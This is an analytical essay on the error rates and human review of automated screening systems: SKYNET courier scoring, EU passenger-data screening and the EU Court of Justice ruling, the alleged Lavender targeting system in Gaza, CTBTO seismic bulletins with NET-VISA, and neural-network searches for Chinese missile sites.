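One slide shows the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The NSA believed that it probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of the television network Al Jazeera. Some accounts imply that he had the highest score of all 55 million, but the slide doesn't show that. The slide lists him as an Al Jazeera employee and a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either.

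Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden in person several times and had received his taped messages for broadcast. Such work requires travelling to places that couriers visit and contacting some of the same people. The press-freedom group CPJ (2015) noted that journalists in Pakistan routinely interview the Taliban and other militants. If a reporter and a courier leave similar phone records, no threshold will separate them, and more data of the same kind may not help. An analyst needs other information, such as the person's job, which the agency already knew in Zaidan's case.

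The researchers presented Zaidan's score as a success because the government already considered him a member of al-Qaeda. The slide includes his terrorism watch list number, so he was under suspicion before SKYNET scored him. It contains no evidence for the suspicion, and the NSA declined to explain it. The algorithm may have looked accurate in this case only because its result matched an earlier judgement that was wrong.

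### What the critics proved and what they assumed

In February 2016 Ars Technica UK published an article by C. Grothoff and J. M. Porup. *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) quotes its opening, which paired the slides with a remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, that "we kill people based on metadata." The article suggested that many of the dead may have been innocent. It made two statistical objections.

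One criticism of SKYNET was that its false positive rate, however low, applied to a very large population. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) repeated the estimate that 99,000 people would be wrongly flagged, which comes from the earlier rate of 0.18%. The later rate gives 4,400, which is still far too many for a list of people to attack.

The other objection came from Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. He said that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its results were worthless. The slides show that the researchers held out each phone before testing on it, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also explains, which answers Ball's second point. But his first point holds, and his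 second may still apply in a weaker form. Couriers swap SIM cards, so the seven pairs may have belonged to fewer than seven people. If one courier had used two of the pairs, the algorithm could have trained on one and been tested on the other.

Defenders replied that a high score was only a lead. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, called the Ars Technica headline sensationalist and recommended a more sober account in the Guardian, which considered the method fairly normal for sifting large amounts of data. An intelligence service has reason to watch a courier and leave him alive, because he may lead it to his superiors. The slides describe their results as preliminary, and the second presentation includes a "human in the loop" step, in which analysts evaluate the travel reports and decide which deserve attention.

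The slides support this reply, but only for 2012. They document an experiment on real phone records and contain no evidence that a SKYNET score led to a strike or of what the agency did with the scores afterwards. The Intercept reported from other leaked documents that the United States often identified drone targets partly through metadata and phone tracking, so some indirect connection is possible. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who believed the United States was trying to kill him, brought a lawsuit that might have produced more evidence, but the government invoked state secrets and the judge dismissed the case. The NSA did not answer SPYSCAPE's question, reported in *SKYNET*, about whether it still used the programme.

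Any drift would have been hard to measure. The couriers held out for testing came from the same small group as those used for training, and the researchers could only hope that their results were "indicative" of performance in actual use. After the slides became public in 2015, any courier could read which habits attracted attention. One who stopped swapping SIM cards would have moved down the ranking without analysts seeing anything unusual.

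### Matching air passengers against lists and rules

The European Union has screened air passengers under a 2016 directive on passenger name records. These are the data that airlines hold about a booking, such as names, contact details, itinerary, form of payment, seats, baggage and travelling companions. Airlines send these records to a national police office called a passenger information unit one or two days before departure, and again once boarding has closed. The directive allows the units to use them only against terrorism and serious crime.

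The unit's software checks passengers against databases, such as lists of wanted people and stolen passports. It can also apply criteria that officials have set in advance. For example, a rule for drug couriers might flag travellers who pay cash for a last-minute ticket, take a roundabout route and carry little baggage for a long stay. An officer must review every match individually before the unit passes it to another authority, such as the border police or customs.

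According to the European Commission's July 2020 review of the system, the software flagged 0.59% of all passengers whose data the units had collected in 2019, and the units passed on 0.11% after checking the matches. For every million passengers, the software produced about 5,900 matches, and officers discarded about 4,800. The EU Court of Justice later found that at least five in six matches from 2018 and 2019 combined were incorrect.

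Germany's early figures were much worse. The Federal Criminal Police Office began screening in August 2018, and by the end of March 2019 it had processed the data of about 1.2 million passengers. The software produced 94,098 matches, and officers confirmed 277. That is a precision of 0.3%, or about 340 matches to review for each one confirmed.

Many of these false alarms occur because airlines collect what they need to sell a ticket, which often doesn't include the passenger's date of birth. The software then has little more than a name to compare with a list of wanted people, and many people share a name. Adding a date of birth would remove nearly all these false matches. If adults' dates of birth were spread evenly over 60 years, two unrelated people with the same name would share one about once in 22,000 cases. Better data would reduce false alarms much less in the rule-based searches,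 because honest travellers also buy last-minute tickets with cash.

Calling the remaining matches "confirmed" can also mislead. An officer who confirms a database match has established that the passenger is probably the person on the list, whereas confirming a rule-based match means only deciding that the case deserves a closer look, which may well end without a charge. These figures therefore measure how many matches the reviewers removed. They give little indication of how many criminals the system caught, and none of how many it missed.

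### Why the Court required human review

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice. In June 2022 (case C-817/19), the EU court upheld the EU directive on passenger data but interpreted it so narrowly that many national systems no longer complied.

The Court accepted that the software made many mistakes but did not think they made the whole system unsuitable, mainly because officers checked the matches afterwards. If officers approved matches as a matter of routine, that reason would no longer hold, and five out of six flagged passengers could face unjustified attention from the police.

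It therefore set conditions for the review. Governments must give officers clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the match is free of discrimination. The units must document their decisions so that others can check them later. If the officer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the officer's conclusion. These rules address the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation, but they cannot guarantee that a tired officer with a long queue will judge independently.

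The Court also excluded self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each criterion, without human intervention or review. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and a criterion that the software changes during use is not determined in advance. The judges were also concerned that if nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, the officer cannot properly review the match and the passenger cannot effectively challenge it in court.

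A self-learning system could adapt to drift, such as smugglers changing their routes after police discover them, without waiting for an official to write a new rule. But it would have to learn from officers' decisions, and officers see only the passengers it has flagged. It would therefore get plenty of feedback about false alarms and almost none about new routes it had missed. Fixed criteria also become outdated, and the directive requires officials to review them regularly. The Court's wording seems to allow a unit to use machine learning to discover a pattern, provided that people then examine the pattern and turn it into a fixed rule.

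Other parts of the judgment limited screening and data retention. A government may screen all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise, it must select particular routes or airports. The directive had provided for keeping every passenger's data for five years. Under the judgment, a government may keep data beyond six months only for passengers whom objective evidence links to terrorism or serious crime.

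National courts applied the ruling soon afterwards. In December 2022 an administrative court in Wiesbaden found the German police's processing of passenger data unlawful, and in October 2023 the Belgian Constitutional Court struck down parts of the Belgian law. In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, was still urging governments to adapt their laws.

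Meanwhile the EU has tried to improve the data. A regulation it adopted at the end of 2024 will require airlines to read passengers' details automatically from their travel documents and send them to the police units through a central router. These details include the date of birth, so matches between people who merely share a name should become much rarer once the router is in service. The change will also make old and new statistics hard to compare. If matches fall sharply, the units will need to work out how much of the fall comes from cleaner data before they draw conclusions about crime.

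### Lavender and the phones that change hands

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to select people for bombing in Gaza. His account relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had served in the war and had first-hand experience of such systems. Unless stated otherwise, the details below about how Lavender operated are their allegations.

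According to these officers, the developers trained Lavender on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system then gave nearly every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Suspicious features included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. At its peak, the system marked as many as 37,000 people.

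About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The military then approved the system for wide use. If that rate held for all 37,000 marked people, about 3,700 were not affiliated with Hamas.

| Programme | Scored | Flagged | Share of flags upheld | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET, best version | 55 million phones | about 4,400 (implied) | unknown | unknown |
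| EU passenger data, 2019 | all reported passengers | 0.59% | about 19% | police reviewers |
| Germany, to March 2019 | about 1.2 million passengers | 94,098 | 0.3% | police reviewers |
| Lavender (alleged) | about 2.3 million residents | up to 37,000 | 90% | intelligence staff, from a sample |

A precision of 90% is far higher than any in the other programmes because the base rate was higher, not necessarily because the algorithm was better. With 3,700 false alarms among about 2.3 million people, the algorithm's false positive rate would have been about 0.16%, nearly the same as that of SKYNET's first random forest. But if 33,300 of the marked people really were militants, at least one resident in 70 was a target, whereas perhaps a few people in a million were couriers.

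The reported figure also measured only affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants there. Affiliation alone does not make a person a lawful military target. One officer told Abraham that the number of marked people kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. Under a broad definition, the system began to flag police and civil defence workers. Officers also described lowering the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. A sample taken under one definition and threshold cannot establish the error rate under another.

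Reviews were reportedly very short. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had few or no women in their ranks. At that speed, ten officers could approve all 37,000 names in about 21 hours each. The check would have caught the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother or if the target only shared a militant's name.

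The system seems to have depended on phones to connect records with people. An officer told Abraham that people in a war change phones all the time, losing them or handing them to relatives and friends. The record may then show exactly the same pattern of movements and calls even though someone else is using the phone. This is real concept drift, and neither the algorithm nor an officer who only listens for a man's voice would detect it.

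The war probably affected the other features as well. The United Nations estimated that within a few months most of Gaza's population had fled their homes, many people more than once. Frequent changes of address may have distinguished some militants from their neighbours in peacetime, but not when nearly everyone was moving. Unless the developers removed or reweighted such features, the false positive rate should have risen after October 2023. No public evidence shows whether they made those changes, or whether anyone repeated the accuracy check when displacement was at its height.

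After earlier strikes, intelligence staff often investigated who had died. Abraham's sources said the military dropped this step to save time when the targets were low-ranking militants marked by the system. If so, it gave up the closest thing it had to ground truth, and an increase in wrongly chosen targets could have gone unnoticed.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources, and denied that the database was a list of people approved for attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the conditions of international law.

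The head of data science at Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence service, had earlier described a similar method in a public lecture at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, which the Guardian later reported. He said his team had used machine learning during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. The team started with known Hamas members, looked for people with similar features, ranked them and chose a threshold. He stressed that intelligence officers made the decisions.

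The lecture shows that Unit 8200 had used such a ranking at least once, which is hard to reconcile with a denial of any system of this kind. It does not confirm the 37,000 names, the 90% or the 20 seconds, which all rest on the officers' testimony. The written rules require an independent check, but officers may not have carried it out. Time-stamped approval records would show how long each review took, but the military has not released any.

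## Detecting nuclear tests with automatic event lists and human review

The International Data Centre in Vienna publishes the kind of records that are missing for SKYNET and Lavender. Its software lists possible seismic events around the clock, and since February 2000 its analysts have checked the list and issued a corrected version for every day. The centre belongs to CTBTO, the organisation building the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. This verification is more open than secret intelligence, since the treaty names the monitoring stations and all 187 signatory states can obtain the data and decide for themselves whether an explosion was a nuclear test.

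The treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, would ban all nuclear explosions but has not yet entered into force. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some stations record ground movement, others record sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, and the rest collect radioactive particles and gases.

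Nearly everything the seismic and acoustic stations pick up is unrelated to nuclear weapons. Graham and Le Bras, in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, counted 666,465 events in the analysts' bulletin from 2000 to 2020. Six were nuclear tests, all of them North Korean, or about one event in 111,000. But the analysts' daily task is to separate real events of any kind from the computer's mistakes, so a real earthquake counts as a true detection, and a false alarm is an event the computer listed that never happened.

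### From a tremor to the daily bulletin

Suppose a small earthquake occurs under the sea. Its waves travel through the Earth and reach some stations within minutes. For each station, software in Vienna divides the average strength of the signal over a short recent period by the average over a longer one. When the ratio passes a fixed threshold, the software records an "arrival". It measures the time, the strength, the direction the wave came from and its "slowness", which depends on how steeply the wave rose to the surface and so gives a rough distance. It also assigns a probable wave type, such as a P wave, which compresses the rock and arrives first, or an S wave, which shears it and arrives later.

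The next step groups arrivals from different stations into events. A program called Global Association has done this since the early 2000s. It divides the Earth's surface into a grid, searches for combinations of arrivals that a single source in each cell could have produced, and chooses among overlapping candidate events.

CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes three event lists that software produces before anyone reviews the events. Standard Event List 1 (SEL1) is ready about an hour after the primary stations record the data. The software then requests data from auxiliary stations that may have recorded the same events. It combines these data with the slower sound waves from the atmosphere to produce SEL2 within four hours. SEL3 adds late data and is ready within six hours.

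Analysts then review every event on SEL3. They delete false events, add signals that the software missed and correct the locations. When the software has merged two earthquakes into one event or split one earthquake into two, analysts reassign the signals to the correct events. They also search for events that the software did not detect.

The analysts' review produces two bulletins. The Late Event Bulletin (LEB) contains every event they save. The Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) is a subset of it, limited mainly to events that at least three primary stations recorded. A final automatic step then removes events that are clearly natural, such as those too deep for anyone to have drilled there. Wave sizes also help tell explosions from earthquakes, since explosions tend to produce large P waves and small S waves, while earthquakes usually do the reverse. The remaining events go on a list of potentially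 suspicious ones.

### How unrelated signals become an event

*NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) reports that as many as 90% of arrivals are false. Wind, traffic, surf and the long tail of vibrations after a real wave can all push the ratio over the threshold. In one week of March 2009, about 120 seismic stations produced roughly 120,000 arrivals, or about six per station per hour.

A rough calculation shows how easily unrelated arrivals can line up. Suppose 50 stations each record six unrelated arrivals an hour, and the software checks whether an earthquake might have happened at a particular place and time. It uses known travel times to predict when the waves should reach each station. If it accepts any arrival within a ten-second window, each station has about a 1.7% chance of supplying one by accident. Fifty stations form 19,600 groups of three, so on average about 0.09 groups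 will fit by chance. A day has 8,640 ten-second intervals, which makes almost 800 accidental groups a day for that one place.

Direction and slowness rule out the great majority of the combinations. But the software repeats the search over the whole globe, so even a tiny fraction of those remaining would fill an event list.

A coincidental signal can also cause the software to misplace a real event. In the same week of March 2009, Global Association placed an earthquake north of New Zealand more than 600 kilometres from where analysts later put it. It had combined two correct arrivals at Australian stations with a signal recorded in Argentina that the analysts did not accept as part of the event.

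### What analysts remove and add

Graham and Le Bras report that from 2000 to 2020, analysts rejected about 43% of SEL3 events when they compiled the LEB, and about 50% did not reach the REB. The seven-percentage-point difference consists of events that analysts saved but that too few primary stations had recorded to qualify for the REB. Analysts added about 20% of the events in the LEB and 17% of those in the REB after the software had missed them.

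Precision was therefore between 50% and 57%, depending on the bulletin. This is far better than in most of the earlier examples, mainly because real earthquakes are common. In 2013, SEL3 contained 54,327 events, about 149 a day, and the LEB contained 42,782.

Even the events that analysts keep need a lot of work. Of the arrivals that belong to REB events, analysts corrected the timing of 47%, changed the wave type of 32% and added 23% themselves. CTBTO mentions "tight deadlines" but gives no time per event. If an event took ten minutes on average, 149 events a day would take about 25 hours of analysts' time.

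Arora and colleagues found that the software missed more, nearly a third of all events. The figures probably differ because the two sources count events that the software put in the wrong place differently. The centre counts such an event as an automatic event that analysts modified, while Arora and colleagues count it as a miss if the automatic version is more than 5 degrees or 50 seconds off.

### A model that also counts silence

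Global Association builds events from the arrivals that stations detected and ignores the stations that detected nothing. Those missing detections can be evidence against an event, because a sensitive station with little background noise should record a strong earthquake 500 kilometres away.

Arora, Russell and Sudderth built a program called NET-VISA that takes this into account. It uses the same list of arrivals as Global Association but asks which set of events would best explain all of them, and the gaps as well. For this it needs a probability model with four parts:

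- Events occur at an average rate of 4.6 an hour worldwide, and each step up in magnitude makes them ten times rarer. Most occur near past earthquakes, but the model spreads 0.1% of the probability evenly over the globe to allow for explosions in quiet places.
- Waves take a known time to reach each station, with a margin of error that the program learns from past data.
- Each station has its own probability of detecting each type of wave, depending on the event's magnitude, depth and distance.
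- Each station also produces false arrivals at its own typical rate, some of them in the tail of an earlier signal.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of events, given the arrivals, is proportional to the probability of those events multiplied by the probability that they would produce these arrivals. NET-VISA can reduce this to a score for each event. It starts with how common an event of that size is in that place, then multiplies by one factor for every station and wave type. If p is the probability that the station detects the wave, the factor is

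1 − p, if the station recorded nothing

p × (probability of these measurements from the event) / (probability of them from noise), if it recorded an arrival

If a station that would detect 95% of such events detects nothing, it contributes a factor of 0.05, which divides the odds by 20. A missed detection at a station that would detect only 10% of them barely changes the odds. An event with a total score below 1 is less likely than the explanation that all its arrivals are noise, so the program deletes it.

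The program has far too many combinations to try them all, so it searches step by step. It first treats every arrival as noise. Then it uses the direction and slowness of single arrivals to propose events, reassigns each arrival to the event that best explains it, and tests 100 random changes to each event's position, time and size. It repeats the last two steps many times, then deletes the weak events.

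NET-VISA placed the earthquake north of New Zealand within roughly 250 kilometres of where the analysts located it, using an S wave from a New Zealand station instead of the signal in Argentina. Global Association has a rule against using an S wave when the software has not detected the P wave before it, but NET-VISA allows for the possibility that the software missed the P wave.

### Tests against the older program

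Arora and colleagues trained NET-VISA on eleven weeks of data from 2009 and tested it on a separate week, using the 832 events in the analysts' LEB as ground truth. At the same precision, NET-VISA found 88.5% of these events and SEL3 found 69.7%, so NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer. The gain was largest for events that few stations had recorded. NET-VISA did slightly worse than SEL3 on earthquakes deeper than 400 kilometres, but there were only 31 of these.

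The test covered only one week, just before the training period, so it shows little about how the program's performance changes over time. NET-VISA also had a small advantage because it could start an event from auxiliary stations and Global Association could not. The data centre's evaluation lasted longer and used the stricter REB as ground truth. The table also includes the centre's later comparison from routine operation.

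| Period | Program | Automatic events | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months from 11 June 2012 | Global Association | 12,458 | 75% | 48% |
| | NET-VISA | 13,575 | 86% | 50% |
| 27.5 hours from 11 March 2011 | Global Association | 1,208 | 69% | 62% |
| | NET-VISA | 876 | 80% | 98% |
| July 2018 to July 2019 | Global Association | – | 70% | 44% |
| | NET-VISA | – | 86% | 47% |

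In the three months of 2012, NET-VISA missed 45% fewer events than the older program, a smaller improvement than in the first test. Precision hardly changed. If analysts had the capacity to review the longer list, they would have opened about 1,100 more events and found nearly 900 more real ones.

The centre introduced NET-VISA cautiously. From January 2018, all its analysts reviewed SEL3 as before and then looked at the additional events that NET-VISA had found. In 2025, 16 years after the project began, a working group of the signatory states approved NET-VISA as the new starting point for the analysts' review, CTBTO reports.

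Researchers are also trying to improve the first step, where a signal must exceed a fixed threshold to count as an arrival. Later programs can't use signals that fall below it. The 2017 paper *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* describes a successor to NET-VISA that works on the raw recordings to avoid this problem, and presents it as one model for the whole processing chain.

Deep-learning programs that pick arrivals are another option. In one test in *Evaluating Multi-station Phase Picking Algorithm Phase Neural Operator (PhaseNO)* (2025), such a program found 93% of the P waves in a reference list from a local network, but only 58% of its P-wave picks were on the list. *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS* (2026) tests another program on distant earthquakes recorded in the United States, and names waveforms unlike those in the training data as a key challenge. Neither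 test used the treaty's network, where most stations are far from any given event.

A different approach looks for new signals that closely match those of earlier events. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) applies this approach to the treaty's stations. The approach suits aftershocks and repeated explosions at one site, but a first test at a new site would have no earlier signal to match.

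### Failed stations, winter noise and aftershocks

The network has changed almost continuously since 2000. As it grew, analysts could include smaller events, and by 2020 the bulletin was complete down to a magnitude of about 3.9, according to Graham and Le Bras. Earthquakes are at least ten times as common with each whole step down in magnitude, so a better network gives analysts more work even if seismic activity stays the same.

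Stations also fail. In 2025 the organisation made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped meeting their requirements or were about to, and the repair of an undersea cable at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean had to wait until 2026. When a station goes down, the network misses more events in the surrounding region, but the outage is easy to notice because the data stop arriving. The centre also uses threshold monitoring to estimate how large an event in a given place could be without the network detecting it. The organisation reviews a station's certification after a major equipment change.

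Noise is harder to notice because the station keeps working. Winter storms at sea shake the ground for days. If the background doubles, a wave four times as strong as the summer background is only twice as strong as the winter one, and may no longer reach the threshold. Because the software divides by the background level, false arrivals do not necessarily increase, and the main effect can be that the system misses weak events.

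NET-VISA originally adapted to such changes by relearning most of its seismic probabilities every week from the latest 60 days of the LEB. Staff chose 60 days using a measure that counted one missed event as much as ten false alarms, a kind of weighting that RAND thought intelligence agencies could seldom set. But by the end of a season, the latest 60 days of data reflect a noise level that is already changing. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that learns from five to ten years of data and then keeps the same values for a year or more. The working group approved this version.

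Long-term values should make the results more consistent and prevent one unusual month from distorting them, but they also adapt more slowly. If a station breaks down, the model may still treat nearby events as likely to be detected there and count the lack of detections as evidence against real events, unless the software receives separate information about the failure.

Aftershocks can increase analysts' workload within minutes. The REB lists 1,078 events for the 27.5 hours starting just before the huge earthquake off Tohoku, northern Japan, on 11 March 2011, about eleven times as many as for an equally long stretch of the summer of 2012. Global Association produced 1,208 events for that period, of which 461 matched nothing in the REB. NET-VISA, which the centre later ran on the same data, produced 876, of which only 14 had no match. With NET-VISA's list, analysts would have had 332 fewer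 events to review and 115 more real ones to start from.

Both programs were more precise on the Tohoku data than in the summer of 2012. Real events were much more frequent, and many were strong enough for a large number of stations to record. But a great earthquake also raises the background noise for days, and Arora and colleagues warn that most stations may then fail to detect even some magnitude 6 aftershocks. Their model assumes that the rate of events and the noise are constant, which is plainly wrong after such an earthquake. It also needed 160 processor cores to keep up with the Tohoku data, compared with six in normal conditions.

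### When the analysts' bulletin is the ground truth

The recall and precision rates above all compare software with analysts' decisions, but analysts miss events too. For the continental United States, Arora and colleagues compared a week of results with a national bulletin that draws on many more stations. The LEB contained 3% of the bulletin's 132 events, and NET-VISA found 14%. About nine in ten of NET-VISA's events there were real by this standard, although most of them would have counted as false alarms against the LEB.

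The centre found the same when two analysts re-examined three days that had already been reviewed. They looked at 116 extra events from NET-VISA and accepted 42, six of which met the criteria for the REB. Precision measured against the analysts' bulletin is therefore somewhat too low, though it is hard to establish by how much without more reviews of this kind. Young and Brogan's *Review of IDC XSEL for Sept 1 2019* examined an experimental list with 318 events for a single day, of which 235 were on neither the automatic list nor the REB. Each of those could be a false alarm or a real event that both the automatic system and the analysts had missed.

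Trends in the bulletin are ambiguous for a similar reason. *Trends in Waveform Data Processing and Analysis at the International Data Centre* (Pearce, 2015) found that analysts had been adding many more signals by hand from the main seismic arrays since 2005. Large differences between stations pointed to poor tuning of the software, but more thorough work by analysts could also have contributed to the increase.

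The software also influences the analysts' decisions. They start from its list, and an event on that list is more likely to enter the bulletin than one they must find themselves. Since 2018 they have also seen NET-VISA's extra events, so its recall of 86% in 2018 and 2019 partly reflects events that it had already shown them. NET-VISA is then trained on the same bulletin. Once NET-VISA supplies the starting list, a type of event that it tends to miss could gradually disappear from the bulletin, making the problem harder to detect.

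Seismologists can check their results against a list of reference events whose locations they know to within 5 kilometres, mostly thanks to dense local networks. In *Reviewing Ground Truth Event Selection*, Gallacher, Garth and colleagues propose criteria that would enlarge the list from 12,278 events to 80,730. But the reference events are concentrated where there are many instruments, and a government that wanted to hide a test would probably choose somewhere else.

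Nuclear tests provide very little ground truth for evaluating NET-VISA. Some critics asked whether the program might overlook a test in a region without earthquakes, since its model assigns a low probability to events there. The unlikely location lowered the score of North Korea's 2013 test by only 12.7 points, leaving a total of 821.5 on the program's logarithmic scale. The small earthquake north of New Zealand, which the program identified from three stations' data, scored just 16, so a similar penalty would matter much more for a faint explosion in an unusual place.

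The older program detected all six North Korean tests, but with so few cases, its true recall for tests of that size could still be as low as 54%. Even the weakest test, in 2006, produced 13 usable arrivals on the automatic list. The centre has no confirmed nuclear test with only three usable arrivals, so it cannot learn from a real case how it would handle one.

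## Searching satellite images for missile sites

Missile sites are about as rare in satellite images as nuclear tests are in the seismic record, but they stay in one place, so researchers can check whether an algorithm found them. *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes a test at the University of Missouri in which a neural network scanned about 88,600 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The area, slightly larger than Austria, contained 16 known surface-to-air missile sites. The network flagged 9,278 small squares, which software merged into about 2,100 candidates. Novices checked the candidates in 42 minutes on average, while more experienced people who searched the images by eye took about 60 hours.

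### Training on 94 sites

A typical site has four to six launch pads in a ring or half-ring around a command post, often with a road connecting them and earth banks around each pad. The launchers are vehicles that move between sites, so a site may be empty when a satellite photographs it. The network therefore had to recognise the layout rather than the weapons.

The network, a standard design called ResNet-101, was first trained on 1.2 million ordinary photographs. The researchers then trained it on images of 94 Chinese missile sites, all outside the search area. For each site they added four images of similar land without missiles, 5 kilometres to the north, south, east and west. They rotated, mirrored and shifted every image and made black-and-white copies, which gave 9,504 versions of each and about 4.5 million in total.

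The copies help with sites that are off-centre or face another way, but they don't add new kinds of site. The team also excluded sites wider than about 250 metres, because they did not fit in the network's input. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the network finds the largest sites.

### One error in two thousand, 19.7 million times

Software cut the search area into about 66,000 overlapping tiles, each 1,280 metres across. A window 256 metres wide then moved over each tile in steps of 64 metres, which gave 289 positions per tile and 19.7 million windows overall. Most points on the ground appeared in 16 overlapping windows, so the network had several chances to find a site that one window cut in half.

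The researchers flagged each window that the network classified as showing a site with at least 99% confidence. If each of the 16 sites accounted for 16 of the 9,278 flagged windows, about 9,000 were false alarms. That is a false positive rate of about 0.046%, or one error in roughly 2,200 windows without a site. Even so, at most about 3% of the flagged windows showed a missile site.

The cross-validation results beforehand were a poor guide to this number. The table multiplies each false positive rate by the 19.7 million windows.

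| | False positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation at 50% confidence | 0.3% | 59,000 |
| Cross-validation at 99% confidence | 1.6% | 315,000 |
| Actual search at 99% confidence | about 0.046% | about 9,000 |
| Rate needed for one false alarm per site | 0.00008% | 16 |

The first two rows look contradictory, because a stricter threshold cannot produce more false alarms. The researchers may have counted a harmless image as an error unless the network also rejected it with 99% confidence.

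The 0.3% rate is also very uncertain, because it amounts to about one error in only 376 original images without a site. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.007% to 1.5%, which would mean between 1,300 and 290,000 false alarms in the full search. Testers would need tens of thousands of such images to measure a rate of one in 2,200 with any confidence.

The rate also varied from place to place. The team divided the area into ten blocks, each one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. In one block the network flagged 0.12% of the windows, six times the share in the block just to the west. The first block contained one missile site and the second had none, so almost all of the difference came from false alarms. An agency that used the rate from one of these blocks to plan for the other would have assigned far too many or too few reviewers.

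### The clustering step that lost a site

A real site should trigger several overlapping windows, while an accidental resemblance may trigger only one, so the researchers used this difference to prune the output automatically. The software first weighted each flagged window by how many other flagged windows lay within 150 metres and how close they were. It then treated the windows as points and repeatedly moved each one towards the centre of its neighbours until the points stopped moving. Points that ended up in the same place became one candidate, scored by the sum of their weights. Finally, the software dropped any detection that had no neighbours.

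This left about 2,100 candidates, covering 136 square kilometres, or 0.15% of the area. Much of the reduction came from merging multiple detections of the same place. Only about one in 139 of the remaining candidates was a real site.

The last rule also removed a real site. The network had flagged it with 99.999% confidence, but no neighbouring window reached the threshold, so the software treated it as a stray detection and none of the six reviewers saw it. Marcum and colleagues traced the error because they already knew the site was there, but in an unfamiliar area nobody would have had a reason to look for it.

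An agency could reduce this risk by keeping isolated detections with very high confidence, or by lowering the threshold for the neighbours of a strong detection. Either change would lengthen the queue. The researchers noted that they could adjust the rule but did not test alternatives.

### What the reviewers found

Three students with an average of about 700 hours' experience with satellite images searched the area without the network. Four novices and two experienced people instead reviewed the network's candidates, accepting or rejecting each one by pressing a key.

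| | Average time | Sites found, of 16 | False alarms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three students, by eye | 59.9 hours | 15, 12, 14 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Four novices, with candidates | 42 minutes | 15, 15, 11, 14 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Two experienced reviewers, with candidates | 43 minutes | 15, 15 | 0, 0 |

The students covered slightly more ground because the network skipped areas where only coarser images were available. After correcting for this, the researchers calculated that the assisted search was 81 times faster. That figure counts only people's time, not the 13 hours or so that the computers needed to scan the images. The groups were also very small, and one of the experienced reviewers had co-written the study and prepared the briefing material.

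Still, the network saved so much time that these weaknesses hardly matter, though it did not help people find more sites. The novices had an average recall of 86%, about the same as the students' 85%.

The four novices spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each candidate, less than airport screeners spend on a bag. Even so, they missed only 5 of the 60 real sites they were shown (15 each), or 8%, and one novice made four of those misses. Most candidates were presumably easy to dismiss. The novices could also go back and correct an answer, which had reduced misses in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment.

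Two of the 16 sites were missing from the researchers' initial open-source list. All three students found both by eye. One has a half-ring of launch pads facing Taiwan, a layout not shared by any of the more than 100 other Chinese sites in the collection. The network still flagged it, but the novice with the most misses rejected it. The network's detection is encouraging for unfamiliar targets, but it is a single case. A site that was missing from the list and that everybody overlooked would not appear in the figures.

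Review capacity becomes a problem again when the search area is larger. If candidates were equally common across China's 9.6 million square kilometres, there would be about 225,000, and a reviewer working at the novices' speed would need 76 hours to check them. A service that repeated the search every week would need two full-time reviewers, who would probably not keep up that pace for long.

### Looking for the parts of a missile site

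The Missouri group then tried to shorten the list. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, repeated the search with a newer network and 101 training sites. It produced 354 candidates, including all 16 sites, so 338 were false alarms. (The paper gives ten times as many raw detections for the first network as the original study does, so the numbers after clustering are the safer comparison.)

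They also trained separate networks to find the parts of a site, namely launch pads, missiles, launchers and groups of launchers. These networks searched sharper images of the land around each candidate. A small additional network then used the number of parts within 150 metres to decide whether to keep the candidate.

| | Sites kept | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer network alone | 16 | 338 | 4.5% |
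| Best combination that kept every site | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| Combination with the best overall score | 15 | 11 | 58% |

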